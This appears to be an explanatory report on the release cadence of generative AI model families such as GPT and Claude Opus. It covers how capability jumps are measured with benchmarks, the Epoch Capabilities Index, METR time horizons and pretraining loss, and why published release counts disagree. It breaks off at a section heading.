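# Release cadence and capability jumps in generative AI model families

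## What counts as a release, a model family and a capability jump?

Generative AI models produce text, images, video or music in response to a request, usually a written prompt. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under a shared name, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude Opus or Google's video generator Veo. The release interval is the number of days between two successive releases in a family, and the release cadence is the pattern of those intervals over time. A capability jump is the gain from one version to the next on a stated measure, and in particular a gain well above the earlier trend.

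These definitions leave open what counts as a release and how to measure a capability gain. Developers use "release" for events that have little in common technically, and researchers measure gains in several ways that often give different results. Resolving these ambiguities requires a rough idea of how developers build the models.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts these numbers slightly so that the correct tokens would have received a higher probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor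 or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because text that a system predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

The base model is the network that pretraining produces. It contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of an answer, because exam papers list questions one after another.

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Developers typically first train the base model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program that checks whether code runs, or a second model trained on human judgments. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*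 that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Since 2024, post-training has also produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Releases are hard to count, in large part because a developer can post-train the same base model more than once and sell each result as a new version.

### How an image or video generator works

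Most image and video generators use a different method, called diffusion. The developer takes real pictures with captions, mixes in random noise in amounts from barely visible to total, and trains a network to estimate which part of the mixture is noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, subtracts a fraction of the estimate, and repeats the last two steps dozens of times until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

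The prompt acts at every one of those steps. A second network turns the words into a list of numbers, and the generator receives that list along with the noisy picture. Many generators then make two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With w above 1, the picture follows the prompt more closely, but the results vary less. Video diffusion systems remove noise from a whole block of frames together, so that a dog in the first second is still the same dog in the fourth. Some image and music generators skip diffusion and predict tokens one after another, as language models do. Image and video generators also go through further training after the main run, for example on pictures that people preferred, so the question of what is new in a "new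 version" applies to them too.

### What developers call a release

The biggest kind of release is a new base model, which the developer pretrains again, usually with more computation or a better method. Developers often don't announce whether they have done this. Outsiders can sometimes guess from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, relays that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had nearly the same loss. One would expect this if Anthropic had further trained the same base model, though similar losses don't prove that it did.

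Releasing a smaller or cheaper tier adds a release date to a model family's history but doesn't necessarily advance the frontier, which is the best score any model has reached on a given measure by a given date. For example, Google sells Gemini 3 Flash, which is designed to be fast and inexpensive, alongside Gemini 3 Pro.

Previews make a model's release date ambiguous. A developer may offer a model to selected customers, or to everyone with a warning that it is unfinished, weeks before general release. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro as "Gemini 3 Pro Preview" and dates it to 18 November 2025, so it treats the preview as the release. A preview can also have more than one version. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, has published a measurement for an "early" Claude Mythos Preview.

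Developers also update models without renaming them, so only a date distinguishes the versions. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4-0613 that June. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5, it could not find scores for the original GPT-4 on several tests and substituted later versions, including one from April 2024 that it describes as a more substantial update. The comparison therefore probably understates the gain. oaoage's table lists a Claude 3.6 Sonnet, but Anthropic released that model in October 2024 as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and users supplied the "3.6".

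Many reasoning models have effort settings that control how much they write before answering. Evaluators often list each setting separately, so one release can look like several on a leaderboard. For example, GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" effort is the same network as GPT-5.2 at a lower setting.

Version numbers do not help much in defining these terms, because each developer picks its own without a common rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. So the strength of the base model hardly changed when the number rose from 4 to 5, but a large change began when it rose by only a tenth, from 5.2 to 5.3. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were not part of the GPT numbering.

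Measuring release cadence requires choosing which releases to count. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses two rules, among others. Under "named releases", it counts the mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and excludes minor variants. Under "SOTA on release" (state of the art), it counts only models that scored strictly higher than every earlier model. Suppose a developer releases a preview on day 0, the general version on day 40, a cheap tier on day 50 and the next general version on day 100. The average interval is 33 days if every release counts, but 60 days if only general releases of the main model count.

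### Benchmark scores and their ceiling

The simplest way to measure a jump is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers count a model's successes. But a benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach its ceiling. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher says that models usually do very poorly on a benchmark at first, and developers then improve them until scores saturate. Scores can saturate below 100% because some questions have wrong answer keys, which no model can be expected to match. By the time GPT-5 came out, models scored close to full marks on most of the tests where GPT-3 had managed a meaningful score, so one cannot compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a single test.

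Scores can also have a floor. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns 25%. If faulty questions cap the score at 95%, a raw score of 60% is halfway up the usable range, since (60 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.5.

Equal gains in percentage points can also represent different amounts of improvement. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while a rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them. Epoch AI considers the first rise arguably harder and more significant, but for simplicity it compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 in percentage points.

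### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around the ceiling. It combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into a single score per model. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), borrowing from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The core formula is:

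probability of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability, which is its ECI, and b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope a sets how sharply scores rise as θ passes b. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, which is the chance of a correct answer on a single question or the expected score on a whole benchmark. When θ equals b, the expected score is 50%.

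Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08. On ARC-AGI, a model with an ECI of 150 should score about 72%, because 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97 and σ(0.97) is about 0.72. A model at 140 should score about 25%. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 59% and 39%. The same ten-point gain in ECI therefore raises the expected score by 47 percentage points on one benchmark and 20 on the other, which is a good reason to distrust a jump that appears on only one benchmark.

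A statistical program estimates all the capabilities and difficulties at once by searching for values that reproduce the observed scores. This works because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, and these overlaps link old benchmarks to new ones. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them, with no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and they are uncertain. Epoch put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so its lead over GPT-5 could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 8.4 points. As a rough guide, Epoch noted that when it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon. It also warns that developers can train towards particular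 benchmarks, which would inflate some models' scores, and that old scores can shift slightly whenever it adds data.

Anthropic maintains its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. According to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so an AECI of 140 is not equivalent to an ECI of 140.

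### The time horizon

METR uses a more intuitive measure, the length of task that a model can handle. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of several files probably holds a password, takes a person seconds. Writing a small script to process a data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internals takes a specialist about eight hours.

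METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure a model's 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for the remaining tasks. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve reaches 50%.

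A model's time horizon is different from how long it can work unattended, though people often confuse the two. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

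The measure is imprecise. METR (2026) put the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, so an estimate of four hours is compatible with two or eight, and it saw little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. On tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. METR also marked results above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it was using in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

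Tenfold increases in time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures only the base model. To calculate it, the developer runs the model on text kept out of training and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss is better.

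overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability on the correct token (a geometric average) went from about 37% to about 40%. That sounds trivial for two models that users found very different, and it shows why small movements in loss deserve attention. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note. Other developers use other text and may cut it into tokens differently, so comparing raw values between companies is not meaningful.

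The larger limitation is that loss misses post-training entirely. oaoage sets OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's AECI scores for the same models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on one measure and almost the same on the other. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on capability.

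### Preference ratings

None of these measures is much use for a picture or a song, where no answer key exists. Evaluators instead show people two outputs for the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and compute a rating for each model from many such votes. The usual name is an Elo score, after the chess system. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook, classes Elo and the closely related Bradley-Terry model as paired-comparison systems. On the customary scale, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of the votes:

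win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 / 1.56 is about 0.64, so people choose the higher-rated model in about 64% of comparisons. That share rises to 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400 points. The ECI uses the same logistic curve, with a benchmark in place of the second model.

A rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the same pool, so a rating of 1,200 on one leaderboard may not be comparable to 1,200 on another. It also depends on who votes and what they ask the models for. If a new image model gains 100 points, it may draw hands better or have a glossier style that voters like, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

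## How has the interval between language models changed?

OpenAI and Anthropic each replace their flagship (main high-end) model about every two months. In 2023 and 2024, the wait for a new GPT or Claude Opus model was typically six months or longer. Most of the change happened during 2025, and the interval has stayed roughly level since. Some figures in circulation are much shorter, such as a new flagship every 18 days or every six days, mainly because they count more companies and more sizes of model.

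### The GPT series

The whole-number versions give the longest record:

| Version | Release date | Months since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 13 |

The last two dates come from OpenAI's developer *Changelog*. The intervals grew until GPT-4 and then shrank, but the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 was still longer than the gap between GPT-1 and GPT-2. A trend line therefore shows a clear acceleration if it starts at GPT-3, but not if it starts at GPT-1.

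The early dates also depend on what counts as a release. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, withholding the full model until that November over concerns about misuse. Dating GPT-2 to November changes the first two intervals from 8 and 15 months to 17 and 7. GPT-3 is dated by its research paper, and outside developers got access a couple of weeks later.

Whole-numbered versions also leave out most of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, splitting 877 days into five intervals averaging 175 days. It released versions 5.1 to 5.6 between GPT-5 and GPT-6, splitting 392 days into seven intervals averaging 56 days. Some of this apparent threefold speed-up comes from a change in naming. OpenAI kept its reasoning models o1 and o3 outside the GPT numbering, but has included reasoning models in it since GPT-5.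 Counting o1 and o3 lowers the earlier average to 125 days, so the interval still more than halved.

The intervals between releases in the GPT-5 generation show no visible trend. Excluding GPT-5.3, they were 98, 28, 84, 50, 76 and 56 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6. GPT-5.3 is hard to date because a coding version reached developers on 24 February 2026 and a chat version followed on 3 March, two days before GPT-5.4.

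Even the last two of those intervals depend on which release date is used for GPT-5.6. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June, announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and released the model generally on 9 July. The interval fell from 76 days before GPT-5.6 to 56 days after it if the July date is used, but rose from 63 to 69 if the June date is used. The June date is arguably fairer, because GPT-6 Astra also went to a limited group first. In *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), the software developer Willison quotes OpenAI as starting with "a limited set of organizations" on 3 September and widening access over the following days.

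### The GPT-6 releases of autumn 2026

After GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's releases came much closer together. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) dates the next pair to 17 November. Including GPT-6 Astra's, the five release dates span 75 days, with intervals of 19, 7, 27 and 22 days, or just under 19 on average.

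But the names after the number are tiers. Astra is the most capable and expensive, Sol is for everyday professional work, Terra is a fast and efficient model and Luna is the cheapest. Sorting the releases by tier gives a different picture:

| Tier | Releases | Intervals in days |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 6 (3 September), 6.2 (17 November) | 75 |
| Sol | 5.6 (9 July), 6 (22 September), 6.1 (29 September), 6.2 (17 November) | 75, 7, 49 |
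| Terra | 5.6 (9 July), 6.1 (26 October) | 109 |
| Luna | 5.6 (9 July), 6 (22 September) | 75 |

A customer who uses only the top model waited 75 days for a new one, longer than the average interval in the GPT-5 generation. The only very short interval was the week between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, when OpenAI also fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

A looser count that adds three models shortens the autumn's average interval between releases from 19 days to about 12. OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model for approved organisations, on 30 October and GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, on 5 November. MacRumors (2026) reports that OpenAI released another version of GPT-6.2 Sol, adapted for ChatGPT's Chat tab, on 23 November.

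### The Claude Opus series

Claude Opus is a better series for measuring cadence because it covers one tier under one name. Opus was Anthropic's top tier until the company added the more expensive Fable and Mythos models above it in 2026.

| Version | Release date | Days since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
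| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

The first date comes from SiliconANGLE's same-day coverage, *Anthropic releases new flagship Claude Opus 4.5 model* (2025). The second comes from Anthropic's post, which The Tech Outlook reproduces in *Anthropic introduces the Claude Opus 4.6 model* (2026). The date of Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps, and the last two dates come from its *Release notes* for developers.

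The date in a model's technical name can differ from its launch date, so it is not a reliable basis for measuring the interval between models. The identifier of Opus 4.5, given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, ends in 20251101, which is 23 days before the launch. Counting from that date to the launch of Opus 4.6 gives an interval of 96 days instead of 73.

The five intervals average 60 days. The last three are shorter on average than the first two, but the third is the shortest, and each interval since has been longer than the one before. Five intervals are too few to be conclusive, but they fit a steady pace of one release every two months, give or take a couple of weeks, at least as well as a pace that is still speeding up.

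The length of the earlier intervals depends heavily on which releases are counted. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024 and Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 444 days apart. Opus 4.5 followed 186 days later. Compared with that 186-day interval, the later average of 60 days looks like a threefold speed-up within a year.

However, Anthropic also released Opus 4.1, on 5 August 2025. Counting it splits the 186-day interval into intervals of 75 and 111 days, and the later fall is then only about a third, from an average of 93 days to 60. It seems better to include Opus 4.1, because Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were also steps of a tenth, and counting only the 2026 steps would exaggerate the acceleration. With Opus 4.1 included, the big change in the Opus series came in mid-2025, when Anthropic went from more than a year between versions to about three months.

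### Why the published counts disagree

The most widely shared figure is that a new model came out every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, traces it to an animated chart that spread on X on 22 September 2026 and drew nearly a million views, but doesn't name the chart's maker. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, reposted the chart and credited someone called Alex with predicting daily releases by early 2027.

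The chart covers only OpenAI and Anthropic and counts 44 major models from the launch of ChatGPT to that day. The 2023 figure of 73 days probably rests on five releases, since 365 divided by 73 is exactly five. One more release would have lowered it to 61 days, and one fewer would have raised it to 91. The 2026 figure is less sensitive to a single release. By 新智元's own count, Anthropic released eight flagships and OpenAI six in the first 265 days of the year, an average of one every 19 days.

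Individually, Anthropic averaged one flagship release every 33 days and OpenAI one every 44, so neither released one every 19 days. Both averages mix model tiers. The article also reports that Anthropic's average fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second half. But only 84 days of the second half had passed by then, enough for about three such intervals, and the interval between Opus models lengthened slightly over the same weeks.

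SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) takes a stricter approach. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, had remarked in June 2026 that only Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be shipping faster. SwiftAlerts tested this by plotting five labs' major releases since the start of 2023, one line per lab:

| Lab | Releases, 2023 to June 2026 | Releases in the last four quarters |
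|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

SwiftAlerts concluded that two labs were speeding up and three were not. It estimated that OpenAI's yearly release rate more than doubled over the period and Anthropic's roughly tripled. Six releases a year is one every 61 days, which is close to the interval between Opus releases.

SwiftAlerts' account of Google is less convincing. Half of Google's releases fell in the last four quarters, a slightly larger share than for Anthropic (46%) or OpenAI (45%). SwiftAlerts calls this a catch-up because Google's release pace was nearly flat through 2025 and then rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026. That may be right, but the similar shares could equally mean that three of the five labs sped up. SwiftAlerts also applies its counting rule a bit loosely. The rule excludes point releases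 to avoid rewarding version-number inflation, but the list includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's tripling is also based on small numbers, from about two releases a year to six. If a lab's true rate never changed and eight releases fell at random across two years, six or more would land in the second year about 14% of the time. Real releases are more evenly spaced than that, so Anthropic's acceleration is probably real, but a handful of releases per lab is too few to estimate its size precisely.

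Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically compiled report that no person reviewed, is at the other extreme. It draws on an online list, the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, which covers ten labs. The count rises from 21 releases in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, so the average interval falls from 17.4 days to 6.6 and then 4.3. The list attributes 63 releases to OpenAI since 2018, while SwiftAlerts has 11 since 2023. The longer period explains some of the difference, but most of it comes from the list's broader criteria for including a release. Keenable's report is useful mainly for showing how much a broad count shortens the intervals.

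The typical interval between releases also depends on whether it is measured by the average or the median. The median is the middle interval when they are sorted by length, so a single long pause barely changes it, and launches that bunch together pull it below the average. OpenAI and Anthropic together released general-purpose models on nine dates between 1 September and 17 November 2026. The gaps between those dates were 2, 19, 6, 1, 8, 19, 14 and 8 days, with an average of 9.6 and a median of 8. The median therefore makes these releases look about a sixth closer together than the average does.

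### Pooling several labs

Combining several labs' releases into one series shortens the intervals between models, even if no lab speeds up. If ten labs each release a model every 60 days, at different times, the combined series has one release every six days on average. A reader who sees only the six-day figure could easily mistake it for the pace of a single lab.

In general, the release rates add up. If the labs' own intervals are T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₙ, the average interval in the pooled series is P, where

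1/P = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/Tₙ

The pooled figure shows how often a buyer faces a new model from any lab, but it doesn't measure how fast each developer works. 新智元 adds at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese labs to the 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic, for a total of 42 in 265 days, or the one every six days in its headline. The average lab among those twelve released one every 76 days. For the same twelve labs to produce a model a day, as Mostaque expects, each would have to release a flagship every 12 days.

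Pooling also creates a false trend when labs are added. If five labs on a 60-day cycle become ten, the pooled interval falls from 12 days to 6, even though no lab has changed its pace. A similar effect is present in the count of ten labs. Mistral and DeepSeek account for 53 of its 223 releases, and neither had released a language model before the autumn of 2023. Some of the rise in releases between 2023 and 2025 therefore reflects new companies.

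Within a single company, too, adding a tier shortens the average interval between launches even if nobody gets a replacement for the model they use any sooner. Anthropic launched Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between 24 July and 9 November 2026, an average of one launch every 22 days. But Opus users waited 60 days for their new version and Fable users waited 69. Anthropic's migration advice for Haiku 5.5 is for users of Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, so people on the cheapest tier waited almost a year.

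This explains most of the gap between the published figures. Five labs that each released a model every 55 days would together release one every 11 days on average. Finding out whether developers have become faster requires comparing the same labs and model tiers over time, and the series that do this mostly give intervals of about two months.

### Leaving out the interval in progress

The second common error is to average only the intervals that have ended. Every series also has an unfinished interval, from the latest model to today, which is easy to leave out because its final length is unknown. Long intervals are more likely to be unfinished at the time of counting, so leaving them out tends to make the average too short.

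If half of a developer's intervals last 30 days and half last 90, the true average is 60. But 90 of every 120 days fall inside a long interval, so a randomly chosen day has a three in four chance of falling in one. The interval that the analyst discards therefore has an average full length of 75 days. Discarding one such interval hardly matters in a record of fifty, but it can matter quite a lot in a record of five or six, which is typical for a model family.

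The bias from leaving out unfinished intervals is worst at the most recent end of a chart, where people look for acceleration. If a chart drawn on 5 December 2026 groups intervals by the month they began, an interval that began on 1 November can appear only if it ended within 34 days. Longer intervals are missing, so the latest point is low whether or not the pace of releases has changed.

Meta is the clearest case of a slowdown that an average of completed intervals misses. SwiftAlerts counts seven major Meta releases, from the first Llama model in February 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025. The six intervals between them average 128 days, or about four months. But when SwiftAlerts published its chart on 20 June 2026, Meta had gone 441 days without another major release. SwiftAlerts avoids this problem by counting releases over the previous four quarters, which gives Meta zero.

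The correction is smaller for Opus. As of 9 November 2026, Anthropic listed nothing newer than Opus 5.5, so the current interval had reached 48 days. Dividing the 350 days observed by the five completed intervals gives a simple estimate of 70 days, which would be the best estimate if a release were equally likely on any day. Opus releases are more evenly spaced than that, so 70 days is probably too high, and a reasonable estimate is between 60 and 70 days.

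### How fast users switch

Users appear to switch to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the half-life of an AI model is six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. The data come from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and passes its customers' requests on to many developers' models.

If a model loses a constant share of its traffic each day, a six-week half-life leaves it with 37% after 60 days and a quarter after 84. With a steady stream of new models, about 63% of all traffic would go to models under 60 days old, which fits the statement that most of it does. Six weeks is shorter than the typical interval between Opus releases. If the half-life is measured from a model's launch, many customers must be moving to another tier or another company before a direct successor is released.

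Vercel's customers probably switch models faster than most. They are largely software teams, and Vercel offers many models through one connection, so switching can be as simple as changing a name in a settings file. A hospital or bank that has to test each model before using it will take longer. The figure also measures traffic, and a few heavy users who always want the newest model can move a large share of it.

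Many people change models without choosing to. OpenAI offers developers a label, "chat-latest", that always points to the model ChatGPT is using at the time. OpenAI says it introduced the label on 5 May 2026 and changed or reissued the model behind it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Those updates have no version numbers of their own, so they are missing from a count of named models.

Price is another reason to move. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5. But a new model rarely behaves exactly like the old one. Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 returns an error if a request tries to turn off the model's thinking step. 新智元 describes a demonstration by Anthropic's Lance Martin in which handling a customer-service ticket cost 2.45 cents on Opus 4.8. Moving the same instructions to Opus 5.5 cut that to 2.02 cents,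 and rewriting them for the new model cut it to 1.83. A team that switches models every two months would have to rewrite its instructions six times a year to get all of the savings.

Users who prefer an older model can keep using it only until the developer withdraws it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026 and, according to 新智元, scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for 14 October, less than six months later. Anthropic gave its customers longer, retiring Opus 4.1 for developers on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after launch, and scheduling the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November, 14 months after its release.

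## Why can developers release new versions so often?

Building a frontier language model from scratch can take most of a year, yet OpenAI and Anthropic replace their main models about every two months. They do this mainly by post-training one base model several times and selling each result as a new version, and by developing several models at once. Competition, more computing power and AI that helps with research probably also shorten the intervals, but the evidence for these is weaker.

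### The production cycle

A new model passes through roughly five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff try out new methods and data, mostly on small models | Continuous |
| Pretraining | One long run produces the base model | One to nine months |
| Post-training | The developer trains the base model to follow instructions and solve tasks | About three months, together with testing |
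| Safety testing | Staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour | Overlaps with post-training |
| Launch | Selected customers get access first, then everyone | A day to two months |

Research is continuous, so a developer doesn't have to repeat it for each release. Research also uses most of the computing budget. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and was on track to spend $9 billion in 2025. It uses a figure of around $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5, or about 4% of the 2024 total.

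Pretraining is the longest single step. In a separate analysis of 38 large models, Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and training methods keep improving while a run is under way. A developer that wants the best model by a fixed date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then

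value of a run of length d ∝ d × e^(−g·d), which is highest when d = 1/g

Epoch AI's central estimates are that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 per year, and the best run length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster research favors shorter runs. If methods improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length falls to under six months.

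If Epoch AI's trend continued, the largest training runs would last about seven and a half months by the end of 2026. But the trend covers only the five largest models at any time, and many important models are smaller. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

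Developers publish much less about the later stages, but Anthropic's loss figures allow a rough estimate of how long they take. In August 2026, the company had an unreleased model with a pretraining loss of 0.238. Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November, has a loss of 0.237. If both come from the same base model, Anthropic spent about three more months on post-training, testing and launch. The August model already scored 175.8 on the AECI, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, so Anthropic must have done some of the post-training by then.

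Even a cycle of eight months is compatible with a release every two months, because the cycles overlap. A publisher that takes a year to produce each book can still bring one out every month. On average,

models in development = length of the cycle / release interval

so an eight-month cycle and a two-month interval require four models in development at once. Anthropic works in this way to some extent. 机器之心 reports that Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went into post-training as one batch. Anthropic then launched them over seven weeks.

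### Several versions from one base model

The best evidence that developers reuse base models comes from Kaplan's article of December 2026, which set Anthropic's pretraining losses beside its capability scores. Three successive Claude models had the same loss to three decimal places:

| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
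| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic released these three models four months apart, and their scores rose by 10.5 points in total without any measurable improvement in how well the base model predicts text. Of that gain, 7.6 points came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first reasoning model of the three, and 2.9 came with the release before it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show the same pattern on a larger scale. Their losses are almost equal, but their AECI scores are 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, and released o1 in between.

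Some of the 2026 Claude models look like further cases. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both have a loss of 0.250, and Fable 5.1 has a barely lower loss of 0.248. Yet Fable 5.1 scores 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 on the AECI. Anthropic may have trained all three from one base model, perhaps with a little extra pretraining before Fable 5.1.

A round of post-training can be quick because it reuses much of the work from the last one. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, or sets of automatically graded tasks. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of them and can reuse most of them for the next model. A team that has built a hundred new environments can add them to the collection and train again without changing the base model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes post-training as the stage that lets a model access knowledge it already has.

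Developers can't keep building new versions on the same base model forever, and they haven't tried to. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than before, so some of the latest releases have new base models. The interval between releases still stayed at about two months, which suggests that pretraining was not delaying new releases by then.

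### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

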